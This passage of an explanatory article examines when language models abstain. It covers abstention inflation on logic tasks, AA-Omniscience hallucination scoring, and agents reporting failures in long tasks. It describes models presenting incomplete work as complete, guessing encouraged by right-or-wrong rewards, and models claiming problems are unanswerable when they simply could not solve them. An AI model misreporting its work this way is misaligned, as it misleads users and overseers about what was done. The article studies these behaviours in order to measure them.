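A 24% average from two pairs of models is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, but two further results support it. The researchers stopped s1.1's reasoning at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed the same on the shortened GSM8K problems and got worse on another set of unanswerable word problems. The other reasoning model followed the same trend. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort, and they could not see how that setting worked.

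Tülu 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, made abstention worse. This is consistent with right-or-wrong rewards encouraging models to guess.

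Part of the problem seems to be that models are unwilling to abstain. When the judge also read the models' reasoning, it found many more expressions of doubt than in their final answers, though it also counted more false alarms. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall with little loss of precision, so the models could recognise more unanswerable questions than they normally declined. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. Li and Gu's later payphone experiment suggests that, at least when information is missing, the main weakness is unwillingness to abstain.

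### Choosing "Unknown" on solvable problems

Models can also abstain too much. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models logic problems whose conclusions were definitely true or false. They ran each problem twice, once with only those two options and once with "Unknown" as a third. They call the resulting rise in abstention "abstention inflation".

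They used 500 problems from each of two sources. FLD consists of artificial logic puzzles that need between 1 and 20 steps of deduction, and FOLIO consists of shorter problems in ordinary language. The figures for wrong answers below follow from the published accuracy and abstention rates, and include any unusable responses:

| Test and model | Right, two options | Right, with "Unknown" | Wrong, two options | Wrong, with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
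| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLD: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 53.0% | 21.6% | 4.6% | 42.4% |
| FLD: GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 23.2% | 38.1% | 7.4% | 69.4% |
| FLD: Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 54.1% | 23.5% | 7.3% | 38.6% |
| FOLIO: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0% | 75.4% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 19.4% |
| FOLIO: GPT-5.4-nano | 84.2% | 72.0% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| FOLIO: Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 88.0% | 79.2% | 12.0% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

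Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, but wrong answers also fell by about 15 points, and every model became more reliable on the problems it still answered. DeepSeek's selective accuracy on FLD, for example, rose from 78% to 92%. Ling and colleagues nonetheless present the drop in accuracy as a serious loss.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option from problems on which models had chosen it, the models got about 66% of them right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. By Chow's rule, a model should decline questions it has a 66% chance of getting right if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least twice the reward for a right one. GPT-5.4-nano got only 52.5% of its declined FLD problems right on the second attempt, barely above chance, so many of its abstentions were sensible.

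Choosing "Unknown" may not be abstention here. Both datasets also contain problems whose conclusion can't be proved or disproved from the given facts, and "Unknown" is the correct answer to those. A model that chooses "Unknown" after failing to find a 15-step proof may therefore be wrongly claiming that the problem is unanswerable instead of reporting that it couldn't solve it. The models' explanations fit this reading. When asked whether they had abstained because they couldn't solve the problem or because it was unanswerable, they gave the second reason in at least 94.6% of cases.

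### Harder problems and different formats

The FLD results are still some of the more direct evidence that released models abstain more on harder problems. All three models chose "Unknown" more often as the number of proof steps grew, with rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.36. The problems all have the same format, so a change of subject can't explain the trend. The correlations are moderate, though, and the abstention rate could exceed 20% even on problems with one to three steps.

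The pattern does not hold across question formats. GPT-5.4-nano answered 50.6% of questions correctly on LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, compared with 61.9% on FLD. But with "Unknown" added as a fifth option, the model chose it on only 5.6% of LogiQA questions, compared with 69.4% of FLD problems. The two accuracies are not directly comparable, because four-option questions offer more ways to be wrong, but a model that abstained according to its chance of being right would have declined more LogiQA questions than FLD problems. Across all four multiple-choice sets, adding the option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average.

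Ling and colleagues argue that models abstain because they have a third option, not because it is labelled "Unknown". In one test they replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and the models chose it almost as often. In one response, the model explained that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. This shows that the label hardly matters, but not that the uncertainty was false. A model with low confidence in both "true" and "false" might use any third option to express that.

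Instruction training seems to be one reason small models answer "Unknown". In Google's Gemma 4 family, the instruction-trained versions of the two smallest models chose "Unknown" more often than the base versions. Most of this difference disappeared in the two larger models, which have 26 and 31 billion parameters. Ling and colleagues suggest that small models don't learn to distinguish impossible problems from difficult ones because the training examples teach the same response to both. They did not examine the training data, so this is a guess.

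### How AA-Omniscience scores abstention

The best recent record of abstention in leading models comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) with 6,000 questions. The current version, launched in October 2026, has 3,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*), so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

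A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. The company then reports three figures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partial answers.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstentions count as zero.

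The net score is the ternary reward with a penalty of 1, so its threshold is 50%. The hallucination rate is close to *w*, the share of wrong answers that pass the threshold. The two would be equal if the model declined only questions it would have got wrong and gave no partial answers.

### Knowing more and abstaining better

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a leaderboard that predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The published figures are enough to work out the rest approximately:

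| Model | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 93% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 76% | 69% | 46 |

Fable answered more questions correctly than Gemini, so it would score higher if there were no penalty for wrong answers. But it answered wrongly more than four times as often. If each wrong answer lost four points instead of one, and neither model changed which questions it answered, Gemini would score about 40 and Fable about −20.

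Gemini may have a better confidence signal, or it may just have a stricter threshold for answering. A strict threshold also removes some right answers, which could explain part of its lower accuracy. Testers could check this by making both models answer every question and counting how many of the questions they had declined each model gets right.

A low hallucination rate does not by itself show that a model is knowledgeable. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the original version of *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% but also a net score of zero.

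The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still makes 10 mistakes, but there are now only 20 questions it doesn't get right, so the rate doubles to 50%.

Something similar happened between two versions of Claude Fable, although the newer one also gave more wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that accuracy on the original question set rose from 65.4% with Fable 5 to 67.2% with Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. These figures imply that wrong answers rose from about 22.0% of all questions to 23.8%. If wrong answers had stayed at 22.0%, the hallucination rate would still have risen to about 67%. More than a third of the increase in the hallucination rate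 therefore came from higher accuracy, and the rest came from extra wrong answers.

The newer model gave more right answers than the older one, but its wrong answers rose by the same amount, so the two models had the same net score. It is still the worse choice for anyone who loses more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one.

Scores have risen quickly since the launch in November 2025. The best model at launch, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. On the later leaderboard for the same version, GPT-6 Astra led with 44. Companies' strengths have also changed. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and OpenAI's and xAI's to higher accuracy. A year later, Anthropic's Fable models led on accuracy, and Google's Gemini models had some of the lowest hallucination rates. Gemini 4 Argon had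 a rate of only 4%, but it was not among the top three net scores, which implies that it answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

Knowledge has continued to improve in the newest models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on accuracy. A more accurate model needs to abstain on fewer questions, but its accuracy doesn't show whether it abstains on those or answers them wrongly.

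AA-Omniscience is more relevant to hard problems than AbstentionBench, because its questions have answers and its hallucination rate is calculated over the questions a given model fails to get right. But it tests recall of facts, not long chains of reasoning. Its headline scores also combine all questions, so they don't show whether a model declines more often as the questions get harder.

### Reporting failure in long tasks

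Models now also work as agents on tasks that take hundreds of steps, and they still often fall short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. When an agent can't complete such a task, declining isn't enough, because the user needs to know which parts failed.

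Suppose a user asks an agent to combine ten spreadsheets into a report, and one of them is missing. The agent gets an error message at step 40 and finishes the report at step 300. The error message shows that the file is missing, so the agent doesn't need to estimate its confidence. If the final report covers nine spreadsheets but presents them as ten, the agent detected the problem but wasn't willing to report it. If a faulty formula instead produces a plausible total, nothing in the work reveals the mistake, so the agent would need either a reliable sense that the total might be wrong or a way to check it.

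Declining the whole task is often the wrong response. If an agent has a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each of 200 steps, and the mistakes are independent, it has a 13% chance of completing the task without one. If it attempted only tasks it was at least 80% confident of completing without a serious mistake, it would refuse nearly every long task, including many in which most of the work would have been useful. An accurate account of what it finished and what it didn't would help the user more than a refusal.

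Unlike a model that declines a short question, the agent also has to keep a record of the obstacle. In GDPval-AA, a test based on professional tasks, the software prompts the model for a summary when the task has filled more than 70% of the text the model can process at once. According to Artificial Analysis, the software then deletes the earlier steps and keeps only the task instructions and the summary. If the summary doesn't mention the missing spreadsheet, the model may have no record of it when it writes the final report.

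The instructions in these tests also treat the two reasons for abstaining differently. In GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, a test built around simulated office projects, an agent can abandon a task if necessary files are missing or the request makes no sense. But the prompt says of this option, "Do not use it to escape difficulty." This rule is reasonable in a test of ability, since an agent could otherwise avoid all the hard work. Because of the rule, though, a low rate of abandoned tasks is not evidence that the agents failed to recognise tasks beyond their ability.

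Scoring gives agents little reason to admit failure either. AutomationBench-AA, which tests work across business apps, gives credit for each objective an agent completes, but a score of zero if the agent breaks something it should have left alone. An agent that stops before doing damage keeps its partial credit but gets no extra credit for reporting which objectives it missed, because the grading programs check only the final state of the apps. In AA-Briefcase, the agent submits a short summary with its files, but the judges who check the work against a list of requirements see only the files, so a warning in the summary would earn no credit from those judges.

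Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, penalises false statements by giving no credit to a document that contains a serious hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. But a document that openly leaves a required part unfinished also gets no credit, because it fails one of the requirements. To measure honest reporting, testers would have to score these two failures differently. They could, for instance, remove a necessary file and check whether the agent reports in its final summary that it is missing.
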